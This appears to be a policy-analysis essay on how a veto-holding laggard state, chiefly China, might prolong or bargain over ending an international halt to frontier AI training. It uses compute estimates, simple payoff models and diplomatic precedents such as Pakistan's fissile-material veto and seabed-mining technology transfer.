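The American lead is much larger in AI computing power. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) put it at about nine to one in October and argued that this matters more than a few months' lead in research.

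The best public evidence on a single site is Cottier and Bye's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026). They counted cooling units in satellite images to work out how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. Their estimate is the 81,000 H100-equivalents mentioned above, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power. They expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

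Chips are the main constraint on catching up. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia and think it unlikely to catch up by 2030. In Epoch AI's full report on Huawei, Nvidia's advantage in usable supply of the fast memory that AI chips need falls from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of that memory rises from nearly three times to nine.

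Power and buildings are less of a problem for China. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count 56 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in the United States and over 24 in China by the end of 2026. The US figure is a little over twice China's, but both figures cover data centres of every kind, and a gigawatt of older or less efficient chips does less computation.

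Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad. In October, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cited an estimate that China had the equivalent of one million H100s through foreign clouds in 2026 and would have 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That would be far more than Horinger provides. The forecast predates America's November restrictions on chips in overseas data centres, so it may now be too high.

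Parrack's nine-to-one compute ratio gives a rough check on Gan's scenario. The model makes research speed depend on the square root of compute, so a laggard that has a ninth of the leader's compute and uses it equally well should do its own research at about a third of the leader's speed. Gan's main case assumes only 13%. At a third, the laggard would fall between the second and third rows of the table above and catch up in roughly eight or nine months. The check is rough because the ratio covers all AI compute, not just what each country's developers use for research.

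A halt lasting several years would give China time to pool most of its chips in one national project. The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%. But Google, probably the American company with the most, had only about 15% of the total. A pooled Chinese project would therefore be much closer to its largest American rival than the national totals suggest.

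### What delay is worth once the laggard reaches the ceiling

In the worked example, each month of delay adds less to the laggard's capability than the month before. The laggard reaches the ceiling after a year, and from then on catching up in models is no longer a reason for it to block a restart. The example does not estimate how much a government would value the months before that point.

A laggard that reaches the ceiling still has an interest in catching up in compute. Its models are as good as the leader's, but it has far fewer chips to improve them with. With a ninth of the compute, it would start the next stage doing research at a third of the leader's speed.

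Gan's main case favors the leader even more. In it, the laggard breaks a three-year halt on the first day, passes the leader and keeps advancing while the leader waits for the scheduled restart. The leader is still first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, less than four months after it resumes training. A laggard that hoped to win the race after a restart would gain even less from matching the leader's models at the ceiling.

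A laggard would want to keep building chips and data centres, and might want the halt to last while it did so. Delay improves its relative position only if its compute grows faster than the leader's. If both double every six months, the leader's nine-to-one advantage in compute would still be nine to one after three years. If the ratio fell to three to one, the laggard's research would run at about 58% of the leader's speed.

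China would probably take a long time to catch up in compute. In an older forecast, the AI Futures Project estimated that China might make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if American enforcement of chip controls stayed mediocre, and in the late 2030s if it became strict. Together with Somala and Bye's forecast for Huawei, this suggests that a two-year halt would raise China's share of the world's compute only a little, while a ten-year halt could raise it a lot. The motive to prolong a halt for the sake of compute may therefore be weak at first and grow later, after the motive to catch up in models has gone.

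A slowly rising ceiling, unlike a fixed one, could let the leader keep part of its lead. Gan shows that if the leader advances at a steady speed *v* that is at least *a*, the gap settles at (*v* − *a*)/*d*. In the example, a leader that could improve by one point a month would see its 20-point lead shrink towards about 2.4 points. The laggard would keep most of its gain from the slowdown, and the leader would not have to stand still while its rival drew level.

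### Would Plan A use up the American lead?

The AI Futures Project's proposal, Plan A, combines a common ceiling with shared research. In Gan's summary of its verified pause, both countries declare their compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, all training happens in audited clusters, and research is transparent.

Some readers objected online that such a pause would cost the United States its lead. One wrote that if a pause began now and barred anything better than Anthropic's most capable model, China would presumably still build its own equivalent, and nobody could then gain a new lead because all research would be in the open. The same reader added that if the deal collapsed, dozens of labs might be able to build superintelligence, where previously only one or two could. Another reader doubted that China would accept a pause that kept it a year behind, and expected it to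 demand parity or at least the right to catch up.

Plan A's reply deals mainly with secret projects. It assumes that a covert Chinese project would have about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or a quarter of one per cent of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029, and so expects the project to move very slowly. Plan A would raise capabilities mostly by adding compute, and less through better algorithms, so that a covert project would have less to copy. The reply rejects the claim that the pause would use up the American lead. According to the reply, better lie detectors and ways of verifying AI work without exposing its secrets would make it possible by 2040 to be very confident that no covert project existed.

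This addresses the worry about cheating but not about legal catch-up. The agreement allows China to reach the common ceiling, so it would not need a secret project to do so. The formal pause in Plan A lasts five years, several times longer than any catch-up time in Gan's tables, so the American lead in models would very probably be gone before the restart. Shared research would speed up the catch-up, but the common ceiling matters more. Doubling *d* in the worked example cuts the catch-up time from twelve months to about eight, and both are short compared with five years.

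The American lead in compute could survive if the United States kept building as fast as China did. That lead would also limit how many of those dozens of labs could get much beyond the ceiling if the deal collapsed. By the late 2030s, China would have little left to gain in models by postponing the restart. If its government still wanted to postpone, it would more likely be because it wanted more chips of its own, had doubts about safety, or hoped to get something in return for its consent.

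## When one more year of delay pays

A government with a veto has to weigh how another year of the halt would improve its position against what it would lose by waiting. A small payoff model, made for this text, illustrates the comparison. Its numbers are invented and do not estimate any real government's interests.

### A model of waiting

Let V be the total gains from AI beyond the halt's limit. If training resumes at date *t*, a state expects a share *s*(*t*) of those gains, and the world avoids catastrophe with probability *q*(*t*). The state also prefers gains sooner, so it discounts later ones at a rate *r* per year. Seen from today, a restart at date *t* is worth

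e^(−*rt*) × *q*(*t*) × *s*(*t*) × V.

Another year of waiting changes the state's share, improves the odds if safety research is making progress, and costs *r* in lost time. For small changes the percentages roughly add up, so the state gains by waiting as long as

growth rate of *s* + growth rate of *q* > *r*.

V has dropped out, which is convenient, because nobody knows how large the gains would be.

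A laggard might expect 30% of the gains from AI if the halt ended today, and 5 percentage points more for each year the halt continues, as it catches up. The leader would expect the remaining 70% today and lose 5 points with each year of delay.

| | Laggard | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the gains today | 30% | 70% |
| Growth of the share per year | +16.7% | −7.1% |
| Growth of *q* per year | +3% | +3% |
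| Total | +19.7% | −4.1% |
| Discount rate | 8% | 8% |
| Prefers to | wait | resume |

Both governments accept the same safety evidence and are equally patient. They disagree only because delay moves the shares.

The disagreement is hard to settle with better evidence. With these shares, the leader would agree to wait only if *q* were growing by more than 15.1% a year. The laggard would go on blocking even a restart that was slowly becoming more dangerous, as long as *q* fell by less than 8.7% a year.

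If the laggard catches up after four years, restarting then is worth about 36% more to the laggard than restarting today, and about 42% less to the leader. In absolute terms, the leader's loss is more than twice the laggard's gain, so the leader could pay the laggard to agree to an earlier restart and both would be better off.

Looking only one year ahead can also mislead. The laggard's share might stay flat for three years while it builds chip factories, then rise by 5 points a year for four. By the yearly test, it should resume in the first year, since 3% is less than 8%. But restarting in year seven is worth about 17% more to it than restarting now, so a laggard that looked that far ahead would wait. This matters for China because its gains in compute would probably come late in a long halt.

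### When the two sides agree

Early in a halt, safety research may progress so fast that both sides want to wait. If *q* grows by 25% a year, the totals are 41.7% for the laggard and 17.9% for the leader, both well above 8%. That growth can't last, because *q* is a probability and can't exceed 100%. Starting from 50%, it would reach that limit in just over three years.

The two states also agree once the laggard has caught up as far as it can. Their shares then stop changing, so each would gain only the 3% growth in *q* from another year of delay, and both prefer to resume training.

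Gan's model of a pause suggests how *q* might change in between. In the model, safety researchers keep working while training is stopped, and each year of their work multiplies the danger at every later level of capability by about 0.36. Gan starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe if development runs at full speed, a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The table applies the yearly factor to that 75% and uses the shares from the example above, with the laggard drawing level after four years. It leaves out any danger from existing models during the halt and the faster progress that a larger stock of chips would allow afterwards.

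| Years of halt | Chance of avoiding catastrophe (*q*) | Growth of *q* over the next year | Leader prefers to | Laggard prefers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 144% | wait | wait |
| 1 | 61% | 37% | wait | wait |
| 2 | 84% | 12% | resume | wait |
| 3 | 94% | 4% | resume | wait |
| 4 | 98% | 1% | resume | resume |

The dispute lasts two years. Gan also considers a lower starting risk of 25%. With the same rate of learning, the leader would then want to resume after one year, while the laggard would still want to wait four, so the dispute would last three. The leader's preferred date depends on safety progress and the laggard's mostly on how long it takes to catch up, so the dispute may last longer if the safety problem turns out to be easier.

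Gan's assumed inputs affect the order of the phases less than they affect the dates. But the order does require that safety research bring large gains early and smaller ones later. If the hard problems came last, the leader could start wanting to wait again after it had stopped.

A freeze halt that holds the shares constant removes the middle phase. Both states then compare the growth of *q* with *r*, and they reach the same answer if they are equally patient and interpret the evidence the same way. Gan likewise assumes that neither country's strategic position changes during a mutual pause while both comply.

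### States that care mostly about survival

So far a catastrophe costs a state only its share of the gains. But governments presumably also want their countries to go on existing. Let W be the value a state places on its own survival, and let it treat a catastrophe in ten years as just as bad as one today. The condition for waiting today becomes

growth rate of *s* + growth rate of *q* × (1 + W/(*s*V)) > *r*.

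The smaller a state's share of the gains, the more weight it gives to safety. If a country with no AI industry expects 1% of the gains, however long the delay, and values survival as much as all the gains together, a safe outcome is worth 101 times as much to it as its share of the gains alone. It will want to keep waiting while *q* grows by more than about 0.08% a year. As its share approaches zero, any improvement in safety is enough to make it want to wait.

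That caution is sincere, because the country would bear the risk of a restart without getting much of the benefit, and it is not catching up with anyone. Most of the world's states would be in the same position. Their governments might still be too cautious from everyone else's point of view, because they would delay gains that go almost entirely to others. Whether they would be too cautious depends on how much all states together value survival, and many people would put that value very high.

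Whether the leader wants to resume also depends on W. In the example, where *q* grows by 3% a year, the leader would also prefer to wait if it valued survival at more than about 2.8 times V. A leader that pushes for a restart in these conditions therefore either places a fairly modest value on survival or is more optimistic about safety than the example assumes.

### Telling caution from obstruction

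A sincerely cautious state and a laggard that is stalling would cast the same vote and give the same reason, that the evidence of safety is too weak. A state loses nothing by saying this. Other governments can't observe what an objector believes about *q*, and the objector's own officials may not agree among themselves. Officials can also easily find safety evidence unconvincing when another year of delay would help their country's industry.

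The leader's position makes it harder to tell whether a laggard's doubts about restarting are sincere. The leader gains from an early restart, and its developers have the most capable models and therefore most of the evidence about them. A laggard has good reason to distrust that evidence even if it has no interest in delay, but the leader has good reason to suspect that the distrust is a pretext for prolonging the halt.

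Repeated objections are limited evidence that a state is objecting strategically. Suppose the other members initially think an objector is equally likely to be strategic or sincere. A strategic state always objects, while a sincere one judges afresh each year and objects half the time. After one objection, the chance that the state is strategic rises to two thirds, and after three, to eight ninths. But a sincere government with a high standard of proof would also object every year. If the members are comparing a strategic state with a sincere one of this kind, the odds are still even after three objections.

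A laggard's conduct is only weak evidence of its motives. A state that trains right up to the ceiling and builds data centres as fast as it can looks strategic, but a cautious government might do the same in case the halt collapses. A state that drops its objection to ending the halt in return for chips may never have doubted the evidence, or it may have decided that the chips were worth the risk.

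A laggard's response to an offer to extend the halt on terms that also stop it from advancing would be some evidence of why it wants delay. A purely cautious state loses little by accepting, but the offer removes the reason for delay if the state wanted time to catch up. The evidence is imperfect because a cautious state may refuse on principle to stay behind, and many governments would have both motives.

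### Why a laggard might want the halt to end

Several things could outweigh the laggard's gain from delay in the example. One is the loss of the benefits that better AI would have brought during the halt. In the model, this loss raises the discount rate *r*, and the laggard would prefer to resume if *r* were above 19.7%. A government with an election next year, or one counting on AI to revive a weak economy, could easily be that impatient. Under a ceiling halt, though, a laggard gives up less than the leader at first, because its own models keep improving until they reach the limit.

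The leader can also keep using its existing models during a halt. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, describes how much such a lead can matter. Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. One Chinese cybersecurity analyst compared China's position to sharpening swords while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. If a halt had begun that month, the leader would have kept this advantage for as long as the halt lasted.

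In the example, a laggard would stop wanting delay if its loss from each year of the leader's advantage exceeded 11.7% of the value of a restart to it. Under a ceiling halt, this loss shrinks as the laggard builds equivalent models. Under a freeze halt, it continues unless the laggard can make up for weaker models by using them more widely. Anthropic warns that China could offset weaker models by adopting AI faster and selling it cheaply abroad. A long freeze might therefore suit China better than the gap in test scores implies.

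A freeze could also leave a laggard permanently behind. A laggard that expects this may refuse to join, or may join and then press for an early end. It would press for an early end only if it expected to do better after the restart than during the freeze.

### Pakistan and the ban on fissile material

In nuclear diplomacy, one state opposed a freeze because it was behind. The Conference on Disarmament, a body of 65 states in Geneva, works by consensus. In 1995 its members agreed on a mandate to negotiate a ban on producing fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in nuclear weapons. The mandate left open whether a treaty would also cover existing stockpiles.

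Talks stalled for years over other disputes. In May 2009 the Conference adopted a programme of work that included them. Pakistan accepted the programme, then kept the Conference from carrying it out. From 2010 it openly refused to let negotiations start, and they had still not begun 15 years later.

Pakistan's government argued that a ban on new production alone would lock in India's advantage in existing stocks, and it wanted a treaty that covered those stocks too. It also objected to a 2008 exemption from nuclear trade rules, which let India import uranium for power stations and so keep more of its own for weapons. Meanwhile, Pakistan kept making plutonium and added reactors at its Khushab site.

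Pakistan used its veto in Geneva to prevent a freeze, whereas a laggard in an AI halt would use one to prolong a halt already in force. Without a treaty, production continued, so deadlock gave Pakistan time to build. Deadlock over ending a ceiling halt would leave the halt in force, which would also give an AI laggard time to build. In both cases, the state that is behind has reason to defend the arrangement that lets it keep building.

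Pakistan's case is therefore good evidence that a laggard may refuse a freeze, but only indirect evidence of how a laggard would vote within a ceiling halt. Pakistan was also open about its motive. It could hardly have claimed that making more plutonium was a safety measure, whereas a state that blocked an AI restart could always cite safety as its reason.

### Goldstein and Salib on second place

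Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expect China to take a similar view of AI. They write that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal, in which it would give up throttling in exchange for pacing.

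In an earlier essay on a joint US–Chinese laboratory, Goldstein and Salib warn that finishing second in the AI race could mean annihilation if war broke out against an opponent with unassailable, AI-powered military dominance. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) compares the contest to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. Running may make sense for someone who starts half a mile from the finish while the opponent starts at the beginning, but two runners who start level should call off the race.

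The payoff model assumes that a 30% share is worth having. In a winner-takes-all race, however, the laggard has a 30% chance of winning and a 70% chance of being dominated. If winning is worth +1, losing −1 and a continued halt 0, a restart is worth −0.4 to the laggard and +0.4 to the leader. The laggard will therefore refuse to restart, whatever its discount rate, until its odds of winning are better than even.

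If losing is twice as bad as winning is good, a state prefers to restart only when its chance of winning is above two thirds. A leader at 70% would narrowly prefer to restart. A year later, at 65%, it would not, and from then on neither side would want to. The laggard's catching up would end the dispute by bringing the leader to support the halt, the reverse of the first example. A leader that expected this would have a reason to insist on an early restart or to refuse a ceiling halt.

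Goldstein and Salib consider the objection to the footrace that each further step ahead in AI may be worth more than the last. They reply that this also favours a truce between close rivals, since a small step ahead is worth least when they are nearly level and the opponent can match it. By the same logic, a state far behind would value the first part of catching up most.

Anthropic, by contrast, thinks talks with Chinese experts on safety are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead. It argues that a close race would push companies to release models less carefully and make governments reluctant to regulate. It thinks tighter controls could "lock in a 12-24 month lead in frontier capabilities".

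These positions are partly about different stages. A large lead may help the leader get the terms it wants at the outset, but it does little to persuade a laggard with a veto to end the halt if the laggard would then have to live with that lead. Goldstein and Salib seem right about this, though their case depends on how decisive victory would be. If second place meant only being somewhat poorer, as it does in most industries, the first payoff model would fit better.

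### What Chinese officials and experts have said

After Amodei's essay in September 2026, Chinese state media presented a slowdown as a way to preserve the American lead. A Global Times editorial called the essay a Cold War playbook and accused Amodei of trying to curb China's AI through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies (*China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, The Straits Times, 2026). On 16 September, the Global Times published interviews with Chinese experts (Qi, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, 2026). One of them, Ma Jihua, who follows the telecom industry, said that those who are ahead and find it hard to stay there want everyone else to slow down, but doubted that any company would really slow down.

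These critics could quote American texts. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes Amodei's prediction that his proposed measures against China would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, called it contradictory to seek both China's cooperation and its containment in the same essay.

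The government itself was more guarded. In his reply of 14 September, as reported in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), the spokesman criticised confrontation and "vicious competition" and called for open and inclusive development, but he did not say that a slowdown would lock in an American lead. Asked to elaborate the next day, he said that China puts equal emphasis on development and security and that safeguards must keep AI from getting out of control, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 15, 2026* (2026). He also pointed to a new edition of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published the day before.

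Others put development first. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount" and opposed restrictions based on "one concern or another", according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026). *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) also reports that experts there wanted innovation to continue alongside safety measures. An academic quoted in *Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game'* (Zhou, 2026) used the phrase "knockout game" to describe a contest China could not afford to lose, and warned that a decline in power could even affect its leverage over Taiwan. This view is close to Goldstein and Salib's footrace but leads to the opposite advice.

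Some also see Cold War history as a reason not to make a deal. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an American columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing how nuclear coordination between Washington and Moscow had slowly grown. The counterpart answered that it had not ended well for the Soviet Union.

There is also evidence of sincere concern. Chen Yixin, head of China's Ministry of State Security, called in September for more oversight and said that AI posed a direct threat to the Communist Party's control (ChinaTechNews, *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, 2026). In the same article, the analyst Paul Triolo described Chinese safety researchers as very concerned about cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. Experts interviewed for *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*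 (Chen, 2026) argued that even the winner of a race could not escape the dangers. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, spoke of a growing need for cooperation on AI (ABC News, *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*, 2026).

All of this is weak evidence about how China would use a veto. The harshest comments came from a state-run newspaper days before a summit, and the experts Qi quotes work on telecoms and trade. The academic whom Zhou quotes and the counterpart in Beijing spoke before Amodei's essay appeared, and most of the others were reacting to American calls for a slowdown. Amodei's version included tighter chip controls, which made it about as close to a freeze as a slowdown can get. None of these statements addresses a ceiling halt that would let Chinese developers catch up, which would be a different offer.

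They fit the prediction that China would resist a freeze. They fit less well with the idea that China would be eager to prolong any halt it joined, because a government that agreed with Gao Wen would be impatient to resume training once its developers reached the ceiling. But a government that agreed with Chen Yixin might want to wait for its own reasons, and other members would struggle to know which view had prevailed in Beijing.

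Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), thought Beijing would ask what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States wants China's help while restricting its access to frontier compute.

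## Capability transfers as the price of consent

A state that gains from delay can offer to stop delaying in exchange for concessions. A laggard would probably ask for a capability transfer, meaning chips, model weights, research results or access to compute, because it lacks these. Lee's remark about access to frontier compute suggests that China would ask for that access first.

### The bargaining range

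In the payoff example, the laggard expects 30% of the gains from AI, and each year of delay moves five percentage points from the leader to the laggard. Suppose the total gains V are 100 and the chance of avoiding catastrophe *q* is 0.90 today, with the other assumptions unchanged.

| | Leader | Laggard | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart now | 63.0 | 27.0 | 90.0 |
| Restart in a year | 55.6 | 30.0 | 85.6 |
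| Effect of waiting | −7.4 | +3.0 | −4.4 |

The laggard should accept any transfer worth more than 3.0, and the leader should be willing to give up to 7.4. A transfer of 5.2, the midpoint, would leave each side 2.2 better off than waiting. If the leader transfers capability, the laggard's share has to rise from 30% to between 33.3% and 38.2%. The outcome within that range depends on which side would lose less if the talks failed, which depends partly on whether the leader could leave the agreement.

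These calculations assume that a refusal delays the restart by exactly one year. A laggard that could keep blocking until it caught up after four years would do better. By then *q* would have reached 100%, and a restart would be worth 36.3 to each side in today's terms. The laggard would gain 9.3 by holding out and the leader would lose 26.7, so the smallest transfer the laggard would accept and the largest the leader would be willing to make would both be about three times as large.

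A veto holder can demand capability transfers for its vote even if it isn't catching up. A state that gains nothing from delay needs no compensation to consent, but the leader still loses 7.4 if that state objects. Such a state may even want training to resume but withhold its consent, gambling that the leader wants resumption more.

In a winner-takes-all race, a capability transfer that improved the laggard's odds enough for it to accept a restart would leave the leader with nothing to gain from one. Transfers can secure consent only if both governments think a restart would produce gains they can share.

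Two governments can trade capability for consent on terms that suit them both while other countries bear part of the added danger. In the example, a transfer that lowered *q* by more than 4.4 percentage points would destroy more value than a year's delay. If a council has given a doubtful member a transfer to stop objecting, that member's vote is no longer evidence that a restart is safe.

### When several states can block

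Suppose three small states each hold a veto, and none gains or loses from delay. The leader bargains for their votes one at a time and compensates each state as soon as it agrees. In each negotiation, the leader and the state split whatever is still at stake equally.

When the leader negotiates with the last state, it can't recover its earlier payments, whether or not the two reach a deal. The full 7.4 is therefore at stake, and the last state gets half, or 3.7. The leader foresees this when it negotiates with the second state, so only the other 3.7 is at stake there, and the second state gets 1.85. By the same reasoning, the first state gets about 0.9, and the leader keeps about 0.9.

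Each state therefore does better by consenting later, so each has a reason to find the evidence unconvincing until the others have signed. With eight such states, the leader would keep only 0.03 of its original 7.4, so it would have little reason to start.

The leader can remove the advantage of going last by transferring nothing until every state has agreed. An equal four-way split would then give each party 1.85. The leader could also promise early signers the same transfer as the last one, which would cap each transfer at about 2.5. Neither approach prevents the states from asking for too much. If all three insisted on 3, the total would be 9 and the deal would fail, even though each would have been better off with 2.

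Sweden's entry into NATO, which needed every member's approval, is a partial precedent for trading consent for capability transfers. Sweden applied in May 2022, and President Erdoğan openly tied Turkey's approval to American permission to buy F-16 fighters. The Turkish parliament voted in favour on 23 January 2024, and three days later the US government approved a $23 billion sale. Hungary voted last, on 26 February, three days after signing a contract for four Swedish fighters. Both countries paid for their aircraft, so Washington's concession to Turkey was permission to buy. China could likewise ask for permission to buy chips in return for consenting to a restart. But the NATO case involved allies admitting a friendly state, and the delay harmed them far less than a blocked restart might harm a leader in AI.

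### What a laggard could ask for

Possible capability transfers differ in how much they narrow the capability gap, how easily they spread to others, and the bargaining position they leave the leader in if the laggard makes another demand.

| Transfer | Effect on the gap | Risk of spread | Leader's position next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief from chip export controls | Modest in models, large in compute | Buyers can resell or move chips | Weaker, though it can stop new sales |
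| Rented compute | Similar, while the rental lasts | Low if inspectors watch its use | Little changed |
| Model weights | Closes the gap in models at once | High, because files are easy to copy | Much weaker |
| Research methods | Depends on the method | High | Weaker |
| Share in a joint project | Changes who gets the gains | Depends on who holds the weights | Stronger if the share is fixed |

Export relief is unusual because the leader's companies would earn money from it. In the worked example of a laggard 20 points behind, doubling its compute would speed up its research by about 41% and shorten the catch-up from twelve months to ten. The effect would be larger after the restart. With two ninths of the leader's compute instead of one ninth, the laggard would do research at 47% of the leader's speed instead of 33%.

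Under Article V of MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, members must give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and the Coalition Technical Body must approve each transfer. Beijing could veto that approval, which would stop Washington from giving a third state chips in exchange for its consent. A laggard could not use its new chips to train above the limit during the halt, but they would be installed and ready the day it ended.

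Model weights are worth most to a laggard early in a ceiling halt and almost nothing once it has reached the ceiling by itself, so its demands would probably shift towards chips as the halt went on. Weights keep their value under a freeze halt. MIRI's limit on post-training would restrict how far the recipient could change an older model, but the recipient could still run it. Sharing the weights would also give thieves a second country to steal them from.

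Research results are harder to value in a bargain. A leader would want its rivals to have most safety findings anyway, since everyone benefits if other countries' models are safer, and a laggard may see no reason to consent in exchange for what it expects to get regardless. It would have more reason to bargain for methods of building more capable AI. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2. A laggard that obtained a comparable method could get as much from a run of 10^24 FLOP as from one of 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP without it, so the transfer would in effect loosen its compute limit without a vote to raise it.

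A share in a joint project could remove the laggard's motive for delay. If the laggard were guaranteed 34% of the gains whatever the restart date, restarting now would be worth 30.6 to it, and restarting in a year 29.1. Waiting without the guarantee would be worth 30.0, so it should take the offer and want training to resume at once. Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting their restrictions, though they do not propose it as a way to win a laggard's consent. The guarantee would be worth little if the leader's own companies could carry on outside the project and keep what they made.

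Money would be the least dangerous payment, but a laggard state worried about its security might refuse it. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to that plan, gives an example in which AI lets the American economy grow by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%. After ten years, the ratio of American to Chinese output would have grown about ninefold, and the United States could easily crush China. A government that took this possibility seriously would want the means to keep up, and no plausible sum of money would be an adequate substitute.

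### Why one payment may not be enough

A single capability transfer is enough if it secures consent to a complete and final restart. But a cautious council would more likely raise the limit in steps, and Plan A describes a ceiling that the two countries raise together. If each step needs consent, the laggard can object every time.

Suppose the leader secures the laggard's consent to the first step by giving it chips that shift five percentage points of the gains, leaving the leader with 65% and the laggard with 35%. If the other numbers are unchanged at the next step, the leader would lose 7.2 from a year's wait and the laggard would gain 2.7. The leader would therefore face almost the same demand as before, and it could not get the chips back.

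After four such transfers, the two would be level. The leader's prospects would have fallen from 63 to 45, a large loss, but smaller than the 26.7 it would lose if the laggard blocked everything for four years. From then on, each side would lose about 2.2 by waiting another year, so a further threat to block would be less believable. A leader might reasonably prefer to trade capability for consent, provided the steps came quickly and the transfers did not make AI more dangerous. A leader that feared domination by the other side would probably stop the transfers well before the two were level.

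Once the laggard agrees to a full restart, it loses its veto, and the leader may stop delivering chips. The laggard will therefore want the chips before it votes, but the leader will want to wait for the vote before shipping them.

Instalments would help both the leader and the laggard. The leader could rent out compute month by month for as long as training continued, or deliver chips in batches after each step. Built-in controls that could disable chips remotely would make deliveries easier to reverse. Scher and colleagues, who want on-chip controls for verification, cite an estimate that controls able to withstand a competent state would take two to five years to develop. They think fitting them to existing chips might take another one to two years. But a laggard would value chips less if someone else could switch them off. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain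 suspected tracking and remote shutdown functions in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that the chips had them.

The leader could also make a single capability transfer in exchange for a change in the rules, under which the laggard would give up its veto over later steps as well as its objection to the first. This transfer would have to be larger, because the laggard would be giving up all its future demands, but the leader would not have to make another.

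### What states have asked for in AI diplomacy

In AI diplomacy, China and many developing states have asked for technology, money and fewer trade restrictions. They made these requests in talks about development and trade, not as conditions for ending a training halt. The requests are therefore evidence of what these governments want, but much weaker evidence of what they would use a veto to get.

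In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for more representation for developing countries. It also opposes using technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to disrupt the AI supply chain, which covers American chip controls.

China sponsored a resolution on AI capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, infrastructure and institutions to develop and use AI. More than 140 states co-sponsored it, and the UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 1 July 2024. The resolution also calls for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment. In these talks China has mostly presented itself as a supplier to poorer states, and it wants access to markets and chips for itself.

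Developing states have mainly sought training, computing power, data and finance. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN members asked the secretary-general for voluntary ways to fund AI capacity-building, and António Guterres has since proposed a global fund of up to $3 billion. Large AI companies spend far more than that on data centres, and a leading state could easily afford it if small states with vetoes asked for nothing more.

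Trade talks come closer to the bargain described here. In October 2025 China announced new export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for chips and much else. When Trump and Xi met in Busan at the end of that month, China agreed to suspend the new controls for a year, and the United States agreed to suspend for the same period a rule that had extended its own export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. So China has used one kind of refusal to get relief from technology controls, on terms that either government could reverse. Rare earths gave China this leverage without any veto, and a seat on a council would add to it.

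### Technology transfer and the deep seabed

The clearest precedent for tying technology transfer to the end of a moratorium comes from deep-sea mining. Parts of the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction are covered with polymetallic nodules, lumps containing manganese, nickel, cobalt and copper. In the 1960s only a few industrial countries had any prospect of collecting them.

On 15 December 1969 the UN General Assembly (1969) declared that states and persons "are bound to refrain from all activities of exploitation" of the sea-bed beyond national jurisdiction, and that nobody was to recognise any claim to the area or its resources, until an international regime existed. The resolution passed by 62 votes to 28, with 28 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Question of the reservation exclusively for peaceful purposes of the sea-bed*, 1969). Support came mainly from developing countries,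 while the United States, the Soviet Union and most other industrial states voted against. Resolutions of this kind do not bind states that oppose them, and the American government never accepted that this one did.

The principle behind it was less divisive. A year later, the UN General Assembly adopted the *Declaration of Principles Governing the Sea-Bed and the Ocean Floor* (1970), which called the area the common heritage of mankind, by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions.

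Governments negotiated the regime from 1973 to 1982 as part of a general treaty on the oceans. They tried to settle everything as one package by consensus, which let each group trade its agreement on one subject for gains on another. Multinational Monitor (1981) described the draft as a compromise in which industrial nations got navigation rights through straits such as Gibraltar and Hormuz. In return, the Enterprise, a new international mining body, would run a matching mine for each one that a commercial consortium developed. Private companies would have to transfer their technology to the Enterprise.

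The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) kept that obligation in Article 5 of its Annex III. A company that wanted a mining contract had to promise to make its technology available to the Enterprise on fair and reasonable commercial terms if the Enterprise could not get equivalent technology on the open market. Developing states planning to mine in areas reserved for them could benefit from the same promise. The obligation would have lasted until ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production.

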